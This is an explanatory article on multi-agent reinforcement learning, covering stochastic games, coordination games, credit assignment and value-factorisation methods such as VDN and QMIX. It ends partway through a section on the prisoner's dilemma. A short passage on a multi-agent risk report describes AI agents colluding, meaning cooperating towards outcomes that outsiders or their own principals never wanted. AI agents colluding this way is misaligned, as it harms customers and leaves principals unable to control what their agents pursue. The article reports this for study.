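# Self-interested and cooperative learning agents: how they learn to coordinate, communicate and negotiate

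## What distinguishes a team of learning agents from a group of self-interested ones?

A learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Researchers call this trial-and-error process reinforcement learning. They call the score a reward and the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. When several agents act in the same environment, each one's results depend on what the others do. Cooperative agents, or a team, all learn from the same reward, while self-interested agents each have their own reward, which may partly agree and partly conflict with the others'.

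Factory schedulers can be a team or a group of self-interested agents, even when the machines, messages and scheduling calculations are the same. If a tyre maker runs one program to schedule its presses and another to schedule its lorries, both serve the company's goal of delivering orders on time and at low cost. When the press scheduler reports that a batch will be ready on Thursday, the lorry scheduler can plan on Thursday, because neither program gains by misleading the other. The situation changes if the company buys its lug nuts from a subcontractor, a case that Stone and Veloso (1997), in *Multiagent Systems*, used to explain why some problems need separate agents. The subcontractor's scheduler may also report Thursday, but perhaps only because Wednesday would mean overtime or because another customer pays more for the earlier slot. Neither company is likely to share its internal information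 with a designer who works for the other, so each builds an agent that represents its own goals.

### One model, two kinds of reward

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A stochastic game extends it to several agents. Its parts are:

- a set of n agents and a set of states S;
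- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) takes the game from state s to state s′;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, the agents observe the state and act simultaneously. Their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Agent i looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ.

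A team is the special case in which all agents have the same reward function, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. Symmetrical aims are not enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contrasts two pairs of agents. In the first pair, both agents want a prize that only one can win, so their aims are symmetrical but their rewards differ whenever one of them wins. In the second, the agents win a prize together or not at all, so their rewards are always equal and they are a team.

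In most practical problems, no agent sees the whole state. A partially observable stochastic game therefore gives each agent its own stream of observations, and the agent's policy can depend only on what it has seen and done. If all the reward functions are equal, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a cooperative team. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that this condition takes one line of code, which makes the environment return the same number to every agent. With a shared reward, there is a best joint policy to search for, whereas with separate rewards, the policies that suit one agent best will usually not suit another, and "best" has no agreed meaning for the group.

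An example from Garrido-Merchán illustrates the team's problem. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8 and must choose a door without consulting the other. The pair scores 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. If both follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split up with probability 0.32. With a penalty of −2, their average score is 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36. With a penalty of −20, it drops to −0.4, and they would do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an average of 0. A controller that saw both signals would average 6.0 with either penalty.

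When two rescuers share the credit for a rescue, a best joint policy exists and can be calculated, although it can look perverse, as when both have good information and neither uses it. If only one of them gets the credit, there may no longer be a single answer to what the pair should do.

### Four small games

A game with one state, two players and two actions each can be written as a table. One player picks the row and the other the column, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

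In pure coordination, two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep to one side.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers receive equal payoffs in each cell, so they are a team. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and moving from a mismatch to either one is a Pareto improvement. Nothing in the table favours left over right, so the game tests whether agents can settle on a convention.

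The stag hunt adds risk. Hunting takes two people, while anyone can forage for mushrooms alone.

| | Hunt | Forage |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Forage | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt also has two equilibria without randomisation, but both players prefer the same one. Both gain by moving from joint foraging to joint hunting, but a player that switches alone drops from 1 to −2. If a player believes its partner will hunt with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so hunting is better only if the player trusts its partner enough to put p above 3/4. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define stag hunts by the inequality h > c ≥ m > g, where h is the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the other hunts, m for foraging together, and g for hunting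 alone.

In battle of the sexes, also known as Bach or Stravinsky, the two players' interests differ because they want to spend the evening together but prefer different concerts.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each shared concert is an equilibrium, and switching from one to the other is not a Pareto improvement, because the agent who gives up its preferred concert is worse off. The game tests whether agents can agree on a concert when each prefers a different one.

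The last game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated. Social dilemmas test whether agents can sustain cooperation when each has a reason to defect, and self-interested learners often cannot.

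The best joint policy of a team is always a Nash equilibrium. If one member could gain by departing from it, the shared reward would rise too, so the policy would not have been the best. Garrido-Merchán also shows that the converse fails, since not every Nash equilibrium is a team's best joint policy. Suppose two agents score 0 if both keep an old convention, K if both switch to a new one, and −P if only one switches. Keeping the old convention is an equilibrium however large K is, because an agent that switches alone brings the score down to −P. A team can therefore get stuck at a worse outcome even though the better one would be stable once reached. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the outcome with the highest total is unstable even when the agents reach it, because each gains by departing from it.

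### A matter of degree

Between a shared reward and wholly separate ones lies a continuous range. Give each of two agents its own payoff plus a weight w times the other's:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + w·Rⱼ

At w = 0 the agents are self-interested. At w = 1 both maximise the same sum, R₁ + R₂, so they form a team. A negative weight describes spite, and at w = −1 one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer use weights that add up to one, (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ, and call an agent prosocial when α is above zero. For α below 1, dividing by the positive number 1 − α gives Rᵢ + wRⱼ with w = α/(1 − α) and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Their "fully prosocial" agent, with α = 0.5, has w = 1.

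Players can escape the prisoner's dilemma without valuing each other's rewards as much as their own. Against a cooperator, a player that gives weight w to the other's reward gets 2 + 2w for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 3w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better only if w exceeds 1/2, so raising w from 0 to 0.4 changes the agents' rewards but not the equilibrium.

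Making rewards equal removes conflict but can leave a coordination problem, as it does in the other two mixed-motive games. In battle of the sexes with w = 1, both players get 3 if they attend the same concert, whichever it is. They no longer disagree about where to go, but they can still end up at different concerts, each trying to please the other. In the stag hunt, setting w = 1 lowers how confident a player must be that the other will hunt before hunting is the better choice, from 3/4 to 3/8, but joint foraging is still an equilibrium.

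### Why the world keeps changing for each learner

The simplest way to train several agents is to run an ordinary single-agent algorithm for each of them. Each agent is then an independent learner, meaning that it treats the other agents as part of its environment and learns only from its own observations and reward. The term describes only what the agent takes into account while learning, so an independent learner may belong to a team or be self-interested.

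The approach has a sound basis when nobody else is learning. Fix the policies πⱼ of all the other agents in a fully observed stochastic game, and agent i faces a Markov decision process with transition probabilities

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ Pr(others choose a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over all their combinations. The best policy in this process is agent i's best response to the others. But the others' policies sit inside the formula. Once they learn too, the probabilities shift, the reward that agent i can expect shifts with them, and the process it was solving turns into another one.

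In the example of the two drivers, if the second driver keeps left 80 per cent of the time, keeping left is worth 0.8 on average to the first. Suppose the second driver then has a few bad encounters and starts keeping left only 30 per cent of the time. Keeping left is now worth only 0.3 to the first driver, although neither the road nor the first driver's behaviour has changed. What the first driver learned was correct at the time but is now out of date. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) gives the common name for this, the moving target problem.

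Proofs that single-agent algorithms converge assume a fixed process, so they do not apply when several agents learn at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that independent learning can still perform acceptably in practice. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if independent learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but this does not determine which equilibrium they reach or how good it is. Giving the agents a shared reward does not stop them from changing as they learn, and it also requires each agent to work out how much of the common score it earned.

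### Reward, behaviour and interests

People call an agent cooperative because of the reward it learns from, how it behaves, or whom it benefits. An agent often meets some of these criteria but not others. Of the three, a stochastic game specifies only the reward. It doesn't include the agents' owners, and behaviour depends on what the agents choose.

In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein concluded that an observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether agents shared a goal. Two self-interested hunters who trust each other will both hunt, so they look like a good team. Agents that are all willing to help can look like rivals. Durfee and Rosenschein discussed the Contract Net, a protocol in which such agents announce tasks and others answer with honest bids. An important task can still go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy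 with work that others could have done.

An agent's reward can also differ from the interests of its principal, which is Hammond and colleagues' term for the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A principal that cares only about its own payoff may still do well to build a prosocial agent, one whose reward also counts the payoffs of others. In the stag hunts that Peysakhovich and Lerer studied, having one prosocial agent in a pair made joint hunting more likely, and joint hunting gave that agent's owner a higher payoff. Conversely, a company could give each of its sales agents a separate target. They would be self-interested agents with a single principal, and might take customers from each other at the company's expense.

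This matters for AI safety because researchers often ask whether an agent is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its principal intends. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning every agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. For example, the subcontractor's scheduler that holds out for a better price may be perfectly aligned with the subcontractor.

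### How the distinction arose

The two kinds of agent had separate research traditions before reinforcement learning became the usual way to build them. Both traditions developed within distributed artificial intelligence, a field less than twenty years old when Stone and Veloso surveyed it in 1997. In the older tradition, distributed problem solving, researchers started from a task. One testbed simulated a network of sensing nodes that each tracked vehicles in their own area and together built a map of all the movements. Researchers measured how quickly the network produced a correct map and how well it coped with lost messages and failed nodes. Since they had programmed all the nodes themselves, they could assume the nodes would share information truthfully.

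Other researchers doubted that assumption. They borrowed the premise that each agent maximises its own payoff from economics and game theory, which study individuals whom nobody has programmed to be helpful. They then asked under what conditions such agents would deal honestly and reach stable agreements. The term "multi-agent systems" originally referred only to this work, but by 1994, Durfee and Rosenschein complained, people were using it for almost any system with interacting parts.

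It is hard to define what separates distributed problem solving, in which agents work as a team, from a group of self-interested agents. Distributed problem solving may require agents that are benevolent, have common goals, or share a single designer. Common goals are an unclear test because agents can agree at one level and differ at another. In PERSUADER, a program that represented the two sides in a labour negotiation, both sides wanted a contract but ranked the possible contracts very differently. A single designer is no clearer a test, because a designer might lay down a few general laws and let the agents pursue whatever plans they like within them.

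Durfee and Rosenschein also considered whether the two names describe research programmes rather than types of system. In two projects of the time, agents built a joint plan out of local pieces. Researchers on one project studied how well the method worked when messages were delayed or agents broke down. Those on the other ignored such failures and studied what happened when an agent was insincere. The first programme varies the environment and takes the agents to be dependable, while the second varies the agents' preferences within a fixed environment.

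Under the formal definition, agents are a team only if they have the same reward function. Two negotiators who rank contracts differently are therefore not a team, even if both want to sign. The definition does not help an outsider who can observe only the agents' behaviour, and it leaves open how close two reward functions must be before the difference stops mattering.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how the agents' objectives relate and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same objective to achieve it, and can be measured as the shortfall from the best possible result. Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive game that still leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, since it includes an overfished lake or two concert-goers sitting in different halls as well as wars and lawsuits.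 Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse because these failures come from the agents' goals. This distinction is probably the most useful part of the classification, since it separates failures that more capable agents might avoid from those that need different incentives.

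The boundary between the first two categories is less firm than their definitions suggest. If two foragers would both rather hunt but have slightly different payoffs, their game is mixed-motive. Yet they agree on the best outcome, and each needs only to be confident that the other will hunt too. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting that miscoordination can also occur when agents' interests are very similar but not identical.

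Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on people who do not appear in the payoff table. If the two prisoners are instead competing shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, then the outcome worth 2 to each is a cartel, and customers are better off when both shops defect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines collusion broadly enough to include agents with complementary interests that work together towards something their principals never wanted, so collusion does not require a mixed-motive game.

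## Why do agents that share one reward still fail to coordinate?

When all agents receive the same reward, none of them can gain at another's expense. They must still learn by trial and error which actions work, and the reward for an action depends on what their teammates do at the same time. A team can therefore settle on one outcome even when another would give every member a higher reward. This failure can occur even in a game with two agents and a reward table of nine numbers.

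### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the pair of actions they chose.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, when both choose a. If one chooses a while the other chooses b, they lose 30. An agent that chooses c never loses anything. Without randomisation, the only Nash equilibria are both choosing a and both choosing b. Both choosing c is not an equilibrium, because the row player could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

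The agents do not see the table. Each runs Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of what each action earns. After an action brings reward r, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. At first the agents choose almost at random, then they gradually favour the action with the highest estimate.

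While the partner chooses at random, it takes each of its three actions a third of the time, so an agent's estimates approach simple averages.

| Action | Row player's average | Column player's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 |
| b | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 |
| c | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 |

Both agents prefer c, and the row player ranks a last, even though a is its half of the best joint action. Garrido-Merchán calls this error by its usual name, relative overgeneralisation. The agent judges an action by how well it works with the partner's current behaviour, rather than by how well it would work once the partner had learned to match it.

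The learners therefore start by playing c together, for a reward of 5. In Claus and Boutilier's runs they then climbed two steps, which gave the game its name. While the column player was settled on c, the row player occasionally tried b, earned 6, and switched to b. The column player could then get 7 from b but only 6 from c, so it switched too, and both kept playing b.

From that point, if only one agent switches to a, the reward falls from 7 to −30. To reach 11, both must switch in the same round, or one must keep choosing a despite heavy losses until the other follows. Suppose the column player is gradually moving from b to a. The row player's best choice is a only once the column player chooses it more than 30/41 of the time, about 73 per cent. Below that, the certain 0 from c or the chance of 7 from b is worth more. Early on, both agents sometimes switch by chance in the same round,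 but this becomes rarer as they explore less. Claus and Boutilier proved that learners whose exploration fades in the right way will almost surely end up at an equilibrium, but their theorem does not establish which one.

Letting the agents see each other's actions helps surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every combination of actions and count how often the partner has chosen each one. Such an agent can learn that it gets a reward of 11 when both agents choose a. But it weights that reward by how often its partner has chosen a, which is rarely, so it makes much the same choices as an independent learner.

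### Five coordination problems

The climbing game combines several difficulties that also occur separately. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) distinguishes five of these difficulties and compares how well different algorithms handle them.

The Pareto-selection problem is the problem of choosing among equally good equilibria. It arises in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where the agents earn 10 if both choose a or both choose c, 2 if both choose b, and a penalty k if one chooses a and the other c. Each agent can choose an action that belongs to an optimal pair, and together they can still incur the penalty, which can be arbitrarily large. When mismatches earn nothing instead, a pair that learns together usually learns to coordinate. In a two-action version, Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated within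 about 50 rounds and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials.

A harsh penalty creates a different problem, which Matignon and colleagues call a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed if the worst payoff when one agent departs from it is lower than the worst payoff when one agent departs from some other joint action. With k = −100 and a partner that chooses at random, a and c yield −30 on average while the mediocre b yields 0.67, so learners drift to b.

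The remaining three problems all make the evidence unreliable. For any independent learner, the environment keeps changing because its partner is learning too. Rewards may also be random. In one variant of the climbing game, the reward of 7 is replaced by either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that gets 14 one round and 0 the next cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance or to a change in its partner's behavior.

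Finally, partners explore. If each of n agents takes a random action with probability ε, then the probability that at least one of them does so in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each agent independently explores with probability ε = 5 per cent, the chance that at least one is exploring at any given step is just under 10 per cent for two agents and 64 per cent for twenty. One agent's exploratory action can cause a teammate that acted correctly to be penalised. If the teammate changes its policy in response, that change disrupts the other agents in turn.

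### Optimistic learners

Early in training, most bad results come from partners' random moves, so an agent may benefit from discounting them. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, each agent remembers the best result each action has produced and ignores everything worse. In the climbing game, the row player's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, the column player's become 11, 7 and 6, and both choose a. To settle ties between equilibria, an agent keeps its current choice unless it finds something better. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds the best joint policy in any cooperative game without randomness. With the coin flip, however, the agents remember b as worth 14 and prefer it to a, although playing b together earns only 7 on average.

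Hysteretic Q-learning, Matignon and colleagues' own method, is a compromise. It uses one learning rate, α, when a result is better than expected and a smaller one, β, when it is worse. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and a partner choosing at random, the estimate for action a settles near the value where upward and downward steps cancel:

0.1(11 − Q) = 0.01(Q − 0) + 0.01(Q + 30), so Q ≈ 6.7

The same calculation gives the row player values of about 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and the column player about 3.3 and 5.4. Both now rank a first, but a milder form of the earlier weakness remains. If both agents settle on b in the coin-flip version, the balance is 0.1(14 − Q) = 0.01Q, so they value b at about 12.7 and have no reason to leave it for a reward of 11.

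Lenient learners handle this by ignoring bad results for an action at first and ignoring fewer as they use the action more, by which time the partner has presumably stopped experimenting. The schedules for leniency and exploration depend on each other, so Matignon and colleagues judged the method too hard to tune and left it out of their comparison.

They did include two other approaches. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast, policy hill climbing") changes an agent's policy slowly while the agent is doing better than its past average and quickly while it is doing worse. Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action's best result recurs and uses that frequency to weight the best result against the average. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which each algorithm found the best joint action in the climbing game. In the last column, every payoff is random, with the same averages as before except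 that the cell in row c and column b averages 6 instead of 0. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Algorithm | Fixed payoffs | 7 becomes 14 or 0 | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 16 | – | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Recursive FMQ did best, but it works only in games with a single state. In a small multi-state game with penalties and a random reward, hysteretic learners succeeded in 39 per cent of trials and the other methods in 14 per cent or fewer. Matignon and colleagues concluded that no algorithm could handle all the problems at once.

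Their results also depended heavily on tuning. In the penalty game with k = −100, plain Q-learning succeeded in 0 to 97 per cent of trials, depending on how fast exploration faded. The best setting multiplied the exploration temperature by 0.997 after each round, and changing this to 0.998 cut the success rate to 73 per cent. Someone facing a new problem would not know the best value in advance.

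A large team isn't necessarily harder to coordinate. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 small actuators that had to push an object to a target. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners got it there in about 20 steps, compared with about three for the best policy. The researchers attribute this partial success to the small number of actuators, at most 16, that can affect the object at any moment.

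### Credit assignment

With many agents, learning can stall even when there are no penalties, because a shared reward reflects only how the team did. An agent can't tell from it whether its own action helped, made no difference, or did harm that others made up for. Working out what each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with 60 agents that each choose when to visit a bar. In the simplest version, every agent picks one night of the week, and a night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/3) to the team's total. Three visitors are ideal for a single night, and the best arrangement sends three agents on each of six nights and crowds the other 42 into the seventh. The third visitor on a night adds about 0.08 to the total, and a fourth takes away about 0.05. An agent that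 learns from the weekly total has to detect effects of this size while 59 others are changing their plans.

Their remedy is now usually called the difference reward. It is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if this agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is what the other agents did, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing.

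Suppose three fire crews face three burning houses. One crew is enough to save a house, and the team scores 1 for each house saved. Crew 1 goes to the first house, crews 2 and 3 both go to the second, and the third burns down. The team scores 2. Without crew 1 it would have scored 1, so crew 1's difference reward is 1. Without crew 2 it would still have scored 2, so crew 2 gets 0, and so does crew 3. Next time, crew 3 tries the third house, but crew 1 experiments by staying at the station. The team scores 2 again. From the shared reward, crew 3 would learn that its move had no effect, but its difference reward rises from 0 to 1.

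The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did, so it shifts the scores of all the agent's options by the same amount. Anything that raises the agent's own score therefore also raises the team's. The same holds for the aristocrat utility, a variant that *COSAC* (2026) describes. It subtracts the average reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one, instead of using a fixed default.

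The bar problem was tested in six versions, ranging from one night out a week to six. Agents with a difference reward based on an average action did well in all of them, while agents that learned from the team total did poorly throughout. A difference reward that instead compared each agent with one that went out every night worked badly when agents went out only once or twice a week.

Difference rewards also have flaws. Crews 2 and 3 both score 0 at the second house, but if both left because of that score, the house would burn. If a job needs three agents, the first to arrive gets no credit, because the job can't be done yet with or without it.

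Difference rewards also don't help in the climbing game. With c as the default action, the row player's average rewards against a random partner become −8 for a, −7.33 for b and 0 for c, so the ranking is unchanged and c still looks best. They remove the noise that teammates add to an agent's reward, but an agent that knows its exact contribution can still learn to avoid an action because its partner has not yet learned to match it.

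The calculation can also be hard to do in practice. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that it requires either the full reward function or a simulator that can be reset and rerun. Teams of language models often meet this condition, since a text exchange can be rerun with one member missing, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) assigns credit this way.

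### Central training and value factorisation

Since about 2017, most work on cooperative teams has given the learners extra information during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm can use any available information, including all the agents' observations and actions, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. This suits robots that are trained in a simulator and then deployed with poor radio links.

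One family of such methods learns a value for the joint action and splits it into parts that the agents can maximise separately. Value decomposition networks (VDN) use a plain sum:

Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

If each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, together they maximize the sum without consulting each other. But few payoff tables can be written as such a sum. If the agents try all nine combinations in the climbing game equally often, the closest additive fit gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average of −3.44. The fitted value of (a, a) is then −9.2 instead of its true payoff of 11, and that of (c, c) is 8.8 instead of 5, so both agents choose c.

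An example from *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no penalties. One agent first chooses between a safe state, where the team always gets 7, and a risky one. In the risky state, the team gets 8 if both agents then choose the second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The closest additive fit gives the coordinated outcome a value of 6.5 instead of 8, so the agent chooses the safe state.

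QMIX allows more than sums. It combines the agents' values with a neural network, on the condition that raising any agent's value never lowers the total:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This monotonicity condition still lets each agent maximise on its own, but it forces the agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its partners do. In the climbing game, the row player should prefer a to b if the column player chooses a (11 against −30), and b to a if the column player chooses b (7 against −30). No monotonic function can represent both preferences, because the first requires Q₁(a) > Q₁(b) and the second requires the reverse.

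QMIX can still find the best cell if its errors in the other values leave that cell ranked highest, and occasionally this happens. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) gives the values from its most successful QMIX run. The value for the best cell was right, at 11.1. The five cells that involve b all had the value −9.54, and the other three were all near 1.7. Each of these values is close to the true average for its group of cells. But if all combinations of actions are equally common, a monotonic fit that ranks a last for both agents has a smaller total squared error, about 1,146 against 1,460, so training tends to pull QMIX away from the correct solution.

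Several later methods relax the monotonicity condition. WQMIX gives less weight to fitting poor joint actions, while QPLEX and ResQ add terms that let them represent any table of payoffs. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method able to represent the right answer may still fail to learn it or keep it. A joint action is stable if, once the agents favour it, further training keeps them there. The paper constructs a game in which the best joint action is unstable under WQMIX, whatever the weights. It also shows that QPLEX can stay stuck at any of several inferior joint actions, and that ResQ can find the best one and then lose it.

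Tao and colleagues propose learning in rounds. Once the agents settle on a joint action, the next round counts only the amount by which a payoff exceeds the one they already get, and treats anything lower as zero. In the climbing game, a team stuck at 7 would next learn from a table with 4 in the best cell and 0 everywhere else. This table has no penalties, and a monotonic function can represent it. The agents still have to try action a at the same time to discover the 4.

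Tao and colleagues found that the method beat its predecessors on predator–prey tasks and on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which agents control units in battles from a computer game. They describe these battles as nearly monotonic. High scores in them did much to establish QMIX, but are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would do in games like the climbing game.

### Learned credit

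Another family of methods trains a separate policy for each agent and uses a central critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward, to judge the results. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), from 2018, uses its critic to estimate something like a difference reward without rerunning the simulator. An agent's credit is the critic's prediction for what the agent did, minus the average prediction over everything it might have done:

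Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

Counterfactual credit depends on how accurate the critic is about actions that nobody took. Moghaddasi (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight simulated agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random over a grid. The simulator can restore any moment, including the state of its random-number generator, and replay it without one agent's contribution, which gives the true difference reward for that step. When the two runs in a comparison used different random events instead of the same ones, the variance of the result was 934 times larger.

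Moghaddasi trained teams with MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method in which each agent's policy changes only a little at each update and a central critic estimates how well the team is likely to do. Standard MAPPO doesn't assign credit to individual agents, so with a shared reward every agent gets the same feedback at each step. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better. Teams trained on the shared reward scored 26.6 per cent, while teams trained on true difference rewards scored 20.9 per cent and did better in all eight pairs of runs. Teams trained on a cruder reward, given for any work done next to the fire, scored 24.7 per cent.

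Credit from a COMA-style critic gave 27.0 per cent, no better than giving every agent the same feedback. Half of those runs had stopped learning because of a technical limit on the policies' outputs, but removing the limit did not help. The critics explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the team's total reward. Yet the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, and they ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for a bulldozer and an aircraft. A critic can predict the total reward well by tracking the fire, because the fire affects it far more than any one agent's next move does.

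The experiment covers only one simulator and one critic design, but it is still the clearest evidence that difference rewards work and that learned substitutes for them may not. The true difference reward is also limited here because it counts only what an action prevents in the same step, so a firebreak gets no credit for stopping the fire later.

### The same game in 2026

Bhustali and colleagues ran nine current algorithms on the climbing game, with 30 training runs each and 25 rounds per game, for a perfect score of 275. Two of the algorithms treat the team as a single agent choosing among the nine joint actions, and both consistently scored 275. VDN never scored above 150, or 6 per round. QMIX reached 275 in only a few runs, and MAPPO never did. Independent PPO, which is MAPPO without the central critic, did about as well as MAPPO. A critic that averages over the partner's possible actions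 gives the agents the same discouraging information they would have gathered themselves.

The DCMAC algorithm gives every agent all the information, both during and after training, but each agent chooses its own action separately. It consistently ended up at 175, equivalent to the 7 that Claus and Boutilier's learners reached in 1998. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that the separate choices cause this. A single controller can make "both choose a" more likely without making "one chooses a, the other b" more likely, but two agents that choose separately cannot, because each can only raise its own probability of a.

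Bhustali and colleagues also measured the loss in a more realistic task than the climbing game, a maintenance problem in which four agents each inspect and repair one component of a system. When the system needed all four components to work, the decentralised teams' costs were on average 0.3 per cent above those of a near-optimal central plan. When one working component was enough, the gap grew to 10.3 per cent.

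Spare capacity makes coordination harder because the agents have to settle which of them does the work. Suppose two components have failed, a repair costs 1, and a breakdown of the whole system costs 10. If the system needs both components, both agents should repair, at a total cost of 2. If it needs only one, only one agent should repair, at a cost of 1. An additive fit makes both agents repair in either system, because repairing costs 4 less than doing nothing when averaged over the partner's two choices. That is right for the first system but costs 1 more than necessary in the second. In the four-component version, VDN and QMIX had costs about 15 and 12.5 per cent above the central plan, compared with about 7 per cent for MAPPO and 6.3 per cent for the best decentralised method.

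These losses are moderate. The best fixed maintenance schedule that Bhustali and colleagues found cost 39 per cent more than the central plan, so every learned team clearly improved on it. DCMAC's agents, which again saw everything, still lost 6.8 per cent. Choosing all actions jointly would avoid most of that loss, but it soon becomes impractical. Four components with three actions each give 81 joint actions, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

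## Why do self-interested learners often end up worse off together?

In a social dilemma, self-interested learners gradually move away from the outcome that is best for the group, even if every agent learns correctly from its own reward.

### Opposite gradients in the prisoner's dilemma

Many agents learn by gradient ascent. Such an agent estimates how its expected payoff would change if it altered its policy slightly (the gradient), then takes a small step in the direction that raises the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is

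2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q

The gradient of the first player's payoff in p is −1, whatever q is, so the first player keeps lowering p until it always defects. The second player, whose payoff is 1 − q + 2p, lowers q in the same way. The sum of the two payoffs is 2 + p + q, whose gradient is +1 in both p and q, so a team that learned from this sum would raise both probabilities to 1.

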